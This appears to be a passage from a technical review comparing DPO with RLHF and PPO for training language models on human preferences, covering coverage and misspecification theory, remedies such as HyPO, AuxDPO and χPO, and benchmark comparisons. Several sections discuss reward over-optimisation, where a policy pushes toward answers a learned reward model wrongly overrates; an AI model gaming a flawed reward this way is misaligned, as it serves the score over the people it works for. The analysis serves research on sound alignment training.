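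They prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample does not rely on unanimous labels or large errors. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two equally good answers and never gives a third, with β at 1. The correct implicit reward is zero for both answers. Now suppose both learned rewards are too low by 0.1. Each answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.452, and the remaining 0.095 goes to the third answer. The ratio between the first two probabilities is still correct, so the DPO loss can't correct the error. Because the reference policy never gives the third answer, the KL divergence is infinite and RLHF's objective is minus infinity.

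As before, the infinity depends on an exact zero. If the reference policy gave the third answer one time in a million, the KL divergence would be only about 1. Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is enough to keep DPO's shortfall from the best policy at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit rewards on the reference policy's answers. Every language model with no exact zeros has global coverage for some $C$. But if there are $10^{235}$ possible 50-token answers, at least one has a reference probability of $10^{-235}$ or less. Covering a policy that always gave that answer would require a $C$ of at least $10^{235}$, which makes the guarantee useless.

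RLHF needs only local coverage, for a simple reason. The reference policy is itself one of the candidates, and its KL penalty is zero. RLHF's best policy must do at least as well, so its penalty cannot exceed what it gains in score. If every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, that gain is at most $2R$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The data therefore need to cover only policies within this distance of the reference, and the constant in RLHF's guarantee is never larger than the constant in DPO's guarantee.

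The same argument doesn't apply to DPO, because DPO never measures the KL divergence on the policy's own answers. Its implicit rewards also have no fixed upper limit, because the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference probability can grow without bound as the reference probability approaches zero.

Poor coverage doesn't always lead to bad answers. Song and colleagues give an example with a linear model in which the best answer is missing from the data, but the answers share enough features for DPO to find it. Developers rely on this kind of generalisation, since nobody can collect comparisons of every good answer. The coverage results show only that the comparisons alone don't guarantee this generalisation.

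### Is RLHF any safer outside the data?

RLHF has an obvious weakness here too, because reinforcement learning searches for high scores even where the reward model is only guessing.

Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail just as DPO does if the reward model gave the third answer in their counterexample an unlimited score. They argue that assuming bounded scores is realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores. Xu and colleagues, whose training experiments on language models favoured PPO, also ran a small test with eight prompts and eight possible answers. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some answers that no comparison covered. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while the KL penalty helped PPO keep these answers unlikely.

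But a bounded score can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues construct a case with four answers. In one version, the data contains ten comparisons, and the reference policy gives a decent answer half the time, a bad answer 40% of the time and each of two rare answers 5% of the time. One rare answer is excellent and the other is worthless. There is a fair chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the data can't show which is which. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the worthless answer 1, the decent answer 0.5 and the others 0. At β = 0.217, the best policy for these scores gives the worthless answer 48% of the time, up from 5%, and the decent answer 48% of the time, down from 50%. RLHF and DPO both arrive at this policy if they share these rewards.

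All the scores in this example lie between 0 and 1. A larger β would keep the probability of the worthless answer low, but it would also keep the policy from settling on the decent answer. Huang and colleagues prove, using a more elaborate example, that in some cases no value of β works well. This doesn't contradict Song's theorem, because a policy at a modest KL divergence from the reference can still give some answers exponentially more often than the reference does, and the constant for local coverage can be correspondingly large.

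*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that PPO did worse than DPO in a comparison, and attributes this to reward models that overrate unfamiliar answers. So the objection is largely right. Song's theorem supports a narrower claim, that RLHF limits how far the policy can move when the reward scores are bounded and β is large enough. This limit doesn't make the scores accurate for the answers the policy moves towards.

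### Restraining the policy

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), by Song and colleagues, keeps the ordinary DPO loss on the fixed pairs. As in RLHF, it also samples fresh answers from the policy and uses them to penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference. This requires no new labels and no reward model. If the penalty keeps the KL divergence below $2R/\beta$, HyPO has the same guarantee as RLHF under local coverage. In practice, the developer has to choose the strength of the penalty by trial. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%, which was still below PPO's published results.

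Fisch and colleagues avoid fresh sampling. They first train a reward model, then train the policy so that the gaps between its implicit rewards match the gaps between the reward model's scores. Because those scores are finite, unanimous labels no longer push the gap towards infinity. If the scores are correct and the training pairs cover every possible answer, the trained policy is optimal for RLHF's objective. To allow for errors in the scores, they can use several reward models and optimise for the worst case among them. This amounts to adding a KL penalty in the opposite direction to RLHF's, averaged over the reference policy's answers, and the same penalty can be added to plain DPO. In tests with preference data that they had skewed towards longer or shorter summaries, these methods beat both DPO and IPO, and with unbiased data they did about as well as those two.

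Penalising KL in this direction is much like continuing to train the policy to imitate the reference policy's answers. Huang and colleagues show that DPO with such a term added still fails on their four-answer problem. The existing guarantees for this approach assume that if the network can represent two policies, it can also represent any blend of them, which is not true of language models.

Their alternative, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one term in the DPO loss. Where DPO uses the log of the probability ratio, χPO uses the ratio plus its log:

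$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \beta\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

This adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the ratio and so limits large increases in an answer's probability much more than KL does. At β = 0.217, a 1-point advantage in reward can multiply an answer's probability relative to another's by 100 under the KL penalty. Under χPO, if the other answer stays at its reference probability, the same advantage multiplies it by about 4. With the same wrong scores in the four-answer problem, χPO gives the worthless answer 15% of the time and the decent one 69%.

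Huang and colleagues chose this divergence because it limits how much worse the reward errors can be on the policy's answers than on the reference policy's. They prove that, with a suitable β, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. Using the same penalty in RLHF gives a similar guarantee. Neither version can find the excellent rare answer when no comparison includes it, and both will limit the probability of an unfamiliar answer even when it is better.

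The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the implicit rewards are bounded and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The best β depends on how well the data cover the policy that χPO is compared with, and the developer doesn't know how good that coverage is. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where the true rewards range from 0 to $R$. If $R$ is 5, that factor is about 22,000.

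## Theory: when the reward model or the language model is too limited

More comparisons can fill gaps in the data, but they can't make a network more flexible. A language model can represent only some of the possible policies, and a reward model only some of the possible rewards. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it can't represent what it is meant to fit, which here is the ideal policy or the true reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO still reach the same policy if both networks have the same limits. If the limits differ, the methods can reach different policies even with unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

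### What DPO does when no policy fits the data

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out where DPO ends up in this situation. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times people compare answers $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ the true rate at which they choose $i$, and $p_{ij}(\hat r)$ the rate that an implicit reward $\hat r$ predicts. If the labels reveal the true rates, DPO finds

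$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{\hat r}\; \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(\hat r)\big)$$

where the search covers only the implicit rewards that the policy can express. If one of them predicts every choice correctly, the sum is zero there and the counts don't matter. If none does, the policy has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the pairs that people compared most often count most.

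Their example has a fair answer, a good answer and a bad answer, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each of them a third of the time. The policy has a single adjustable weight, θ, which starts at 0, and its probabilities for the three answers are proportional to

$$\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

Raising θ makes the fair answer more likely and the good answer less likely, so the policy can't favour both over the bad answer, even though people prefer both.

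With β at 1, people's choices between the fair and bad answers call for a θ of 1. Their choices between the good and bad answers call for −2, and those between the fair and good answers for −0.5. DPO has to settle on a compromise, which depends on the counts:

| Method | Fair–good comparisons | Good–bad | Bad–fair | θ | Probability of fair, good, bad | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
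| No training | – | – | – | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.896 |
| DPO | 10 | 10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | any | any | any | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 |

With the lopsided counts, DPO makes the best answer less likely and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. The calculation assumes that the labels match the true rates exactly, so label errors do not cause this. Poor coverage does not cause it either, because the reference policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time and people compare every pair.

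The slope of the loss at θ = 0 shows how lopsided the counts have to be. DPO moves θ in the direction of

$$0.231\,n_{\text{bad–fair}} \;-\; 0.462\,n_{\text{fair–good}} \;-\; 0.381\,n_{\text{good–bad}}$$

and the loss has only one minimum, so the sign of this expression decides which side of zero the solution is on. With five comparisons of each of the other pairs, DPO goes the wrong way once people compare the bad and fair answers 19 times or more. A larger β doesn't help much. It shrinks θ in proportion, to 0.04 at β = 10, but never changes its sign.

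If the reference policy had written both answers in each pair, the three counts would have been about equal and DPO would have improved the policy. The harmful counts would have to come from other data, such as the public datasets that developers often reuse. The worry is therefore realistic, but we can't tell from the example how often real counts are bad enough to matter.

RLHF with a correct reward model moves θ the right way whatever the counts. Its expected reward is

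$$\frac{e^{\theta} + 2e^{-\theta}}{1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}}$$

which has a slope of $(1-2)/3 = -1/3$ at θ = 0. The KL penalty is at its minimum there, so its slope is zero. Lowering θ therefore improves RLHF's objective, and lowering θ makes the good answer more likely. The counts appear nowhere in this calculation. They matter only for how accurately the reward model learns the scores.

RLHF has this advantage only because its reward model is more flexible. If the reward model were restricted to scores of the form $(s, -s, 0)$, as the policy is, it would learn $s = 0.40$ from the lopsided data. Reinforcement learning would then produce the same policy that DPO did.

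### AuxDPO

When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference policy, and RLHF's solution has a simple approximate form. In the example it is

$$\theta \approx \frac{r_{\text{fair}} - r_{\text{good}}}{2\beta}$$

The bad answer's reward does not affect the RLHF solution, because this policy cannot act on it. That reward still affects the DPO solution, because θ is the only parameter DPO can adjust to fit people's choices about the bad answer.

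AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds a trainable number to each answer's implicit reward. It allows only combinations of these numbers that would leave RLHF's approximate solution unchanged. In the example, it can add one number to both the fair and good answers and a different number to the bad one. Adding 1.5 to the fair and good answers, with βθ at −0.5, reproduces every gap between the true rewards. Because the fit is perfect, the counts no longer affect the result, and AuxDPO always finds θ = −0.5/β.

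AuxDPO matches RLHF only when β is large. At β = 10, AuxDPO's θ is −0.050 and RLHF's is −0.053. At β = 1, they are −0.5 and −1.0.

For a language model, AuxDPO trains two extra numbers for each preference pair, one per answer. A penalty in the loss discourages values that would change RLHF's solution. The theory assumes far more possible answers than weights, which leaves many permitted sets of values, but a real dataset has far fewer answers than the model has weights. Unless the gradient for some answer is a linear combination of the gradients for others, the constraint is satisfied exactly only when all the extra numbers are zero, which gives ordinary DPO. Any improvement over DPO must then come from enforcing the constraint loosely.

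AuxDPO improved on DPO in the team's tests. They trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each scored the preferred answer in a pair above the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons, and IPO beat AuxDPO in one. The team also had the 8-billion-parameter model write answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Before this training, it got 25.4% right. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it got 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The difference was smaller after training on some of the exam questions themselves, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. The team didn't train any models with RLHF, so these results don't show that AuxDPO gets closer to RLHF's solution.

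### Four combinations of limits

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask which method performs better when the reward model, the language model, both or neither is too limited. They judge a policy by RLHF's objective, using the true reward instead of the learned one, and assume unlimited data and perfect training.

| Reward model | Policy | RLHF or DPO? | Online DPO |
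|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Equal | Reaches the same solution |
| Adequate | Limited | RLHF is at least as good | Never beats RLHF, and may not improve on DPO |
| Limited | Adequate | DPO is at least as good | Reaches the same solution as DPO |
| Limited | Limited in the same way | Equal | Can beat both |
| Limited | Limited in a different way | Either can win | No general ranking |

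If only the policy is limited, RLHF can't do worse than DPO, because it learns the true reward and then finds the best policy that the network can represent. To show that DPO can do strictly worse, Shi and colleagues use an example that amounts to the same one-weight policy with different rewards. Two answers are equally good, with a reward of $r$, and the third has a reward of 0. Comparisons of one good answer with the bad one push θ up, and comparisons of the other good answer with the bad one push it down by the same amount. If people compare all pairs equally often, DPO leaves θ at 0, and the policy gives the bad answer a third of the time, whatever β is.

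RLHF does better here if β is less than a third of $r$. It moves θ far in either direction, so the policy almost always gives one of the two good answers. With $r$ at 1 and β at 0.1, RLHF's policy scores 0.89 after the penalty, against 0.67 for DPO's. But RLHF's gradient is also zero at θ = 0, so an actual run would need random noise to get started. Gopalan and colleagues object that this kind of example depends on symmetrical rewards, whereas theirs does not.

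Online DPO doesn't help in the symmetrical example. It samples answers from a policy that gives all three equally often, so the new comparisons cancel out as the old ones did. Shi's team prove that it also fails with a more elaborate way of choosing pairs, which sometimes takes one answer from a policy pushed further from the reference and the other from a policy pulled back towards it.

If only the reward model is limited, the ranking reverses and DPO does better than RLHF. Suppose the rewards are the same and the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score the bad answer halfway between the two good ones. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so this limit doesn't affect it. It finds the ideal policy, which has a value of 0.96 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.67 for RLHF's policy.

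Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had found a similar weakness in RLHF for simple linear models. If the reward model can't represent the true reward, their bound on RLHF's shortfall contains a constant that doesn't shrink with more data. DPO's bound contains β times the KL divergence between the best policy in the family and the ideal one, which they argue a developer can control by tuning β. Tuning β won't always work when the policy is limited too. In Shi's symmetrical example, DPO returns the same uniform policy at every β. Lowering β makes the ideal policy more extreme, so the divergence grows about as fast as β shrinks.

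### Where online DPO helps

When both networks have the same limits, online DPO can do better than either RLHF or plain DPO because it changes which pairs people compare. In the example with fair, good and bad answers, suppose the policy generates new pairs, people label them, and DPO refits, repeating until nothing changes. At β = 1, the probabilities settle at 0.11, 0.63 and 0.26. The expected reward is then 1.36, compared with 0.896 from the lopsided dataset and 1.42 from RLHF with a correct reward model.

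In this theory, the labels on the fresh pairs reflect people's true preferences. RLHF's second stage gets no new preference labels, since it relies on a reward model fitted earlier. If a reward model with the same limits as the policy had been fitted to the lopsided data and then used to label the fresh pairs, online DPO would have ended up with the bad policy again. So in this example, online DPO needed the new labels as well as the fresh answers.

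Even when the reward model and the language model are both adequate, online DPO and RLHF can update the language model differently on the way to the same solution. Shi and colleagues prove that, with well-chosen pairs of responses, online DPO's gradient approximately follows RLHF's. The approximation gets worse when rewards cover a wide range or when the implicit rewards are still far from the true ones.

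### Which network is more likely to be too limited?

Size alone doesn't answer this. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion, which might suggest that the reward model was the weaker one. But the policy has the harder job. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token before it knows how the answer will end. The ideal policy therefore needs a value for every possible next token, based on the rewards of the answers that the reference policy might go on to write:

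$$q(\text{token}) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(\text{finished answer})}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and its reward is 1 if the second token is right and 0 otherwise. After one opening token, the reference policy gets the second token right 90% of the time, and after another it does so 10% of the time. With β at 1, the values of the two openings are 0.93 and 0.16. The reward model can score the answer from the second token alone, but the ideal policy must also encode that one opening is worth 0.78 more than the other. This difference comes from the reference policy's probabilities for the second token, not from anything in the reward.

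Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, which would make the case that favours RLHF the more common one. The argument is reasonable, but it compares how complicated the targets are and doesn't measure whether any particular network is big enough. It also doesn't cover reward models that are much smaller than the policy.

### How many comparisons each method needs

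The same difference can matter when both networks are flexible enough but data are scarce. Shi and colleagues study a task with two-token answers, in which $d$ numerical features describe each choice and only $k$ of them affect the reward for the first token. A method designed to find sparse rewards can learn this one from relatively few comparisons. DPO has to learn the token values described above, which can depend on all $d$ features because they also reflect what the reference policy would write next.

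With $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the predicted reward gaps is of the order of

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\;\text{ for sparse reward learning}, \qquad \frac{d}{n}\;\text{ for DPO}$$

The paper cites earlier research in which a reward model needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. If $k = 50$ of $d = 1{,}000$ features matter, $k\log d$ is about 345. Ignoring constants, DPO would then need about three times as many comparisons as RLHF.

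The proof covers less than these formulas suggest. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only once $n$ is at least of the order of $d^2$, or about a million comparisons here. The fast rate for reward learning requires a search over sets of features, which is usually impractical when there are many features. For a practical alternative, the theorem guarantees only the slower rate $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than DPO's rate once $n$ reaches $d^2$. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

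The result also depends on the policy choosing tokens one at a time. If it instead scored whole answers from the same features as the reward model, both methods would need the same amount of data. Ordinary reward model training also doesn't search for sparse rewards, so RLHF as people practise it might not need less data than DPO.

Nika and colleagues had already shown that the two methods can need different amounts of data, using linear rewards and a matching kind of policy. Leaving out a term that both methods share, RLHF's shortfall in expected reward is of the order of $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ and DPO's is of the order of $d_P/(\beta n)$, where $d_R$ is the number of reward features, $d_P$ is the number of policy features and $n$ is the number of comparisons. RLHF therefore has an advantage when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. Halving the penalty β doubles the number of comparisons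 DPO needs for the same guarantee. Shi's result shows a gap even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features.

### Tests with small language models

Shi and colleagues tested their four cases on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. A separate model trained to recognise harmless text supplied the "true" reward. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. For the adequate reward model, they used the true reward itself.

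RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. It also did worse when both were limited, which the team attributed to their reward model being more restricted than their policy. When neither was limited, RLHF's lead over online DPO grew as the team multiplied the rewards by larger numbers, which their theorem on gradients predicts.

These results agree with the theory, but the setup makes some of them unsurprising. The runs that favour RLHF used the true reward, which a developer never has. They show what RLHF can do with a perfect reward model, but not how good a reward model has to be before RLHF outperforms DPO. The runs also used online DPO, so they provide little evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset.

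The team tested data efficiency separately, using fixed datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs. They trained one copy of the model with DPO and another as a reward model, then compared the rewards each learned. As the data became scarcer, the reward model outperformed DPO, whether the labels marked the better answer or the safer one. This supports the general claim that DPO learns rewards less efficiently, but it doesn't test the sparsity explanation, because the reward model was an ordinary one.

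### A disputed condition on the reference policy

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* gives a reason the two methods can differ however flexible the networks are. Its condition for equivalence is that RLHF's best policy must favour the preferred answer in every pair. This condition fails if the reference policy favours rejected answers strongly enough.

The three-answer example with β = 5 did not meet this condition, yet both methods had the same solution. An appendix to the paper says that the algebra behind DPO works whichever answer is more probable, but still claims that the two objectives are equivalent only if the condition holds.

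The proof of that claim works only if everyone who compares a pair of answers gives it the same label. But when labels are unanimous, widening the gap between the answers beyond RLHF's solution lowers the DPO loss whether or not the condition holds, so the argument would prove that the two methods always differ. The difference comes from the problem with unanimous labels that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described, and it has nothing to do with the quality of the reference policy.

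The paper's evidence about poor reference policies is more useful. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with β at 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset. However, a pair can fail the condition simply because people preferred the longer answer. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to be less probable however good they are.

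In another experiment, the team damaged the reference policy by training it to imitate rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, the DPO models had length-adjusted win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. The team's own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), requires a larger gap between the preferred and rejected answers than DPO does, and its win rates were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that a larger gap helps when the starting model is bad. But the team didn't run RLHF from the same damaged models, so the experiment can't show that DPO and RLHF respond differently to them. CPO also adds a term to RLHF's objective, so it optimises for a different policy than RLHF does.

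The paper also argues that weak gradients trap DPO in policies that have improved on the reference policy but still favour the rejected answer. Every pair starts training with the same gradient weight of 0.5, so the gradients are not weak at first, but the weight falls later. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log of the reference policy's ratio between the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities is −10. By the time the two answers are equally likely, the weight is 0.27. If the log-ratio is −47, which is typical of the spread in the paper's data, the weight at that point is 0.009. So DPO can take a very long time to reverse a strong initial preference. But when the condition fails, RLHF's best policy is usually in the same supposed trap, still favouring the rejected answer because the KL penalty stops it from moving further from the reference policy.

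The paper accepts that RLHF can also favour the rejected answer. It argues that RLHF does this openly, as the best trade-off between a reward and a penalty that the developer chose, and that the developer can respond by adjusting β or improving the reward model. With DPO, the paper argues, the loss keeps falling, and the developer can't tell from it that the policy still favours rejected answers. This is a fair criticism of relying on the loss curve. But DPO already computes the probabilities of both answers in every pair, so a developer can easily count the pairs in which the preferred answer is still less likely, and can lower β just as in RLHF.

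## Controlled experiments: the two methods trained on the same data

In theory, either method can do better, depending on the data and on what the networks can represent, so experiments on real language models are needed to show which usually does and by how much. Early results conflicted. DPO did better in the paper that introduced it, but PPO did better in two studies of larger models published a year later.

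### DPO's first tests, 2023

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task whose true reward they knew. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue the opening of a film review positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. They did 22 training runs with various methods and settings, including four values of β for DPO and four KL targets for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence.

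DPO even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. PPO lost here because it didn't find the policy that maximises RLHF's objective for the true reward, even after the team had normalised the rewards and tuned PPO's settings further. That policy has the highest reward of any policy at the same KL divergence, since one with more reward and no more divergence would score better on the objective. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PPO is hard to run well, but not that a well-run PPO would lose to DPO.

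The second test used real human choices. The team trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At high temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J before this training, while DPO's fell much less. The team had barely tuned DPO's β. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

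People then compared the two policies' summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary was better, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. The team reasonably used the second prompt for their main results because it matched people's choices better, but DPO's lead over PPO in GPT-4's judgments was small enough for a change of wording to reverse it. People agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons.

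The third test, on the Anthropic dialogues, had no working PPO baseline. The team found a public PPO model but could not get it to beat the plain 2.8-billion-parameter model they were using for DPO. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128, in which a model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks one. DPO did about as well as this or better, with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer. Best-of-128 is a strong baseline, but it involves no reinforcement learning, so this test doesn't show whether DPO or PPO is better.

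### PPO with better settings, 2024

Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO did poorly in academic tests because of how people ran it, so they tried three changes. They normalised advantages, which rescales the learning signal within each batch so that a batch of unusually high or low scores doesn't produce an outsized update. They used larger batches, which average over more answers before each update. They also updated the reference policy slowly towards the policy being trained.

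| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory coding problems solved | Contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The dialogue scores come from a public reward model that the team did not use in training. The coding model had five attempts at each introductory problem and 1,000 at each contest problem.

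These settings determined whether PPO improved or worsened performance on code, but they hardly mattered on dialogue. DPO scored 0.611 on dialogue, so PPO was well ahead before any of the three changes. The moving reference policy also changes what PPO optimises, because the KL penalty then applies to movement away from a recent average of the policy itself. The policy can therefore move far from the supervised model in small steps that each incur little penalty.

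For the dialogue test, the team trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap shrank to two percentage points when GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, which PPO beat 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

A second dataset, SafeRLHF, contains separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The team preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Starting from a model with ordinary instruction training, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Much of DPO's shortfall came from the data. Its safety rate rose to 71.8% when the team first trained the starting model to imitate the dataset's safe answers, and to 80.8% when they also removed pairs in which both answers were unsafe. Removing pairs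 in which both were safe raised the rate to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score, measured relative to a public model called Beaver, fell from 2.46 to −2.86.

The team's main table compares that last version of DPO with a PPO model that scored 1.69 for helpfulness. This makes DPO look worse than it had to, since the earlier version was more helpful than that PPO model, though much less safe. But PPO also improved when it began from the better starting model. It then scored 4.47 for helpfulness, higher than every version of DPO, and 99.6% for safety, higher than every version of DPO trained on fixed pairs.

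The methods differed most on programming. On the contest problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten of them. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the problems and the PPO model solved 22.4%. The DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved none. On the introductory problems, a version of DPO trained on the model's own programs did worse than the supervised model at all three sizes tested. PPO did better relative to the supervised model as size increased. It solved 29.4% of the problems to the supervised model's 30.0% at 7 billion parameters, and 44.4% to 38.6% at 34 billion.

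Those results are weak evidence about human preferences. Test cases determined whether each program was correct, so PPO had a near-perfect reward and no learned reward model to exploit. DPO's score of zero is also suspicious in the same way as Rafailov's failed PPO model. DPO training starts from the supervised model, so a run stopped before the first step would have scored 15.2%. The result shows that DPO can fail badly on pairs of this kind, but not how well a carefully monitored DPO run would have done.

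### The same pairs for both methods

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the fairest of the early comparisons. The team started from TÜLU 2 13B, the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets, capped at about 61,000 pairs. PPO used reward models fitted to the same pairs that DPO trained on, and prompts from the same dataset, so it had no extra labels or prompts. The team tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks.

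PPO was ahead on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. It led by 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Instruction following and factual knowledge were practically level. The averages hide a lot, though. This is PPO's score minus DPO's for each dataset:

| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
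| StackExchange votes | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic dialogues | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

PPO's safety lead comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots. Without that dataset, PPO would be 0.2 points behind. Training on the Arena data lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. If so, PPO may have come out safer because it learned those preferences less thoroughly. That would be good for users, but it would be odd to count it as better preference learning.

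The coding result is more reliable, since PPO led on all five datasets. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning step by step on maths or reasoning problems, even without examples of how to do so. The team thinks this may explain the gains in reasoning.

The data mattered far more than the method. The team trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The starting model scored 56.8, so some datasets made it worse. The best results came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, meaning language models supplied the answers and the judgments. Dataset size was a poor predictor of quality. About 9,000 pairs from HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset, did as well as nearly 159,000 Anthropic pairs.

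In UltraFeedback, each answer has an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Averaging the separate scores instead of using the overall one raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0. This 0.7-point gain from relabelling the same data is as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

A better reward model improved the policy only slightly. The team replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one fitted to the same UltraFeedback pairs. This raised the score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank answers correctly, from 61.0 to 73.6, but the resulting policy improved by only 0.6 points on average. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a wider mixture of data had the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, but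 produced the worst of the four policies.

The larger reward models were more useful when the team chose PPO's prompts to suit the test. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set, the best policy reached 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the starting model. But adding maths and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve the overall average, and in one case it was a disaster. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion one. PPO with the 70-billion reward model and the mixed prompts averaged 58.9. (A sentence in the paper has DPO beating PPO on Llama 3, but the published scores show the reverse for the standard prompts.)

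The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites both of these 2024 studies for its claim that well-tuned PPO can outperform DPO. Zeng and colleagues print a table in which GPT-4 prefers PPO to DPO by 42% to 30%, but those figures come from Xu's dialogue test. Neither work adds new experimental evidence for PPO.

### Newer models and GRPO

More recent work often replaces PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. This average takes the place of PPO's value function, so there is one less network to train. GRPO is better known for training models on maths problems with checkable answers, but it can also carry out RLHF's second stage using a learned preference reward.

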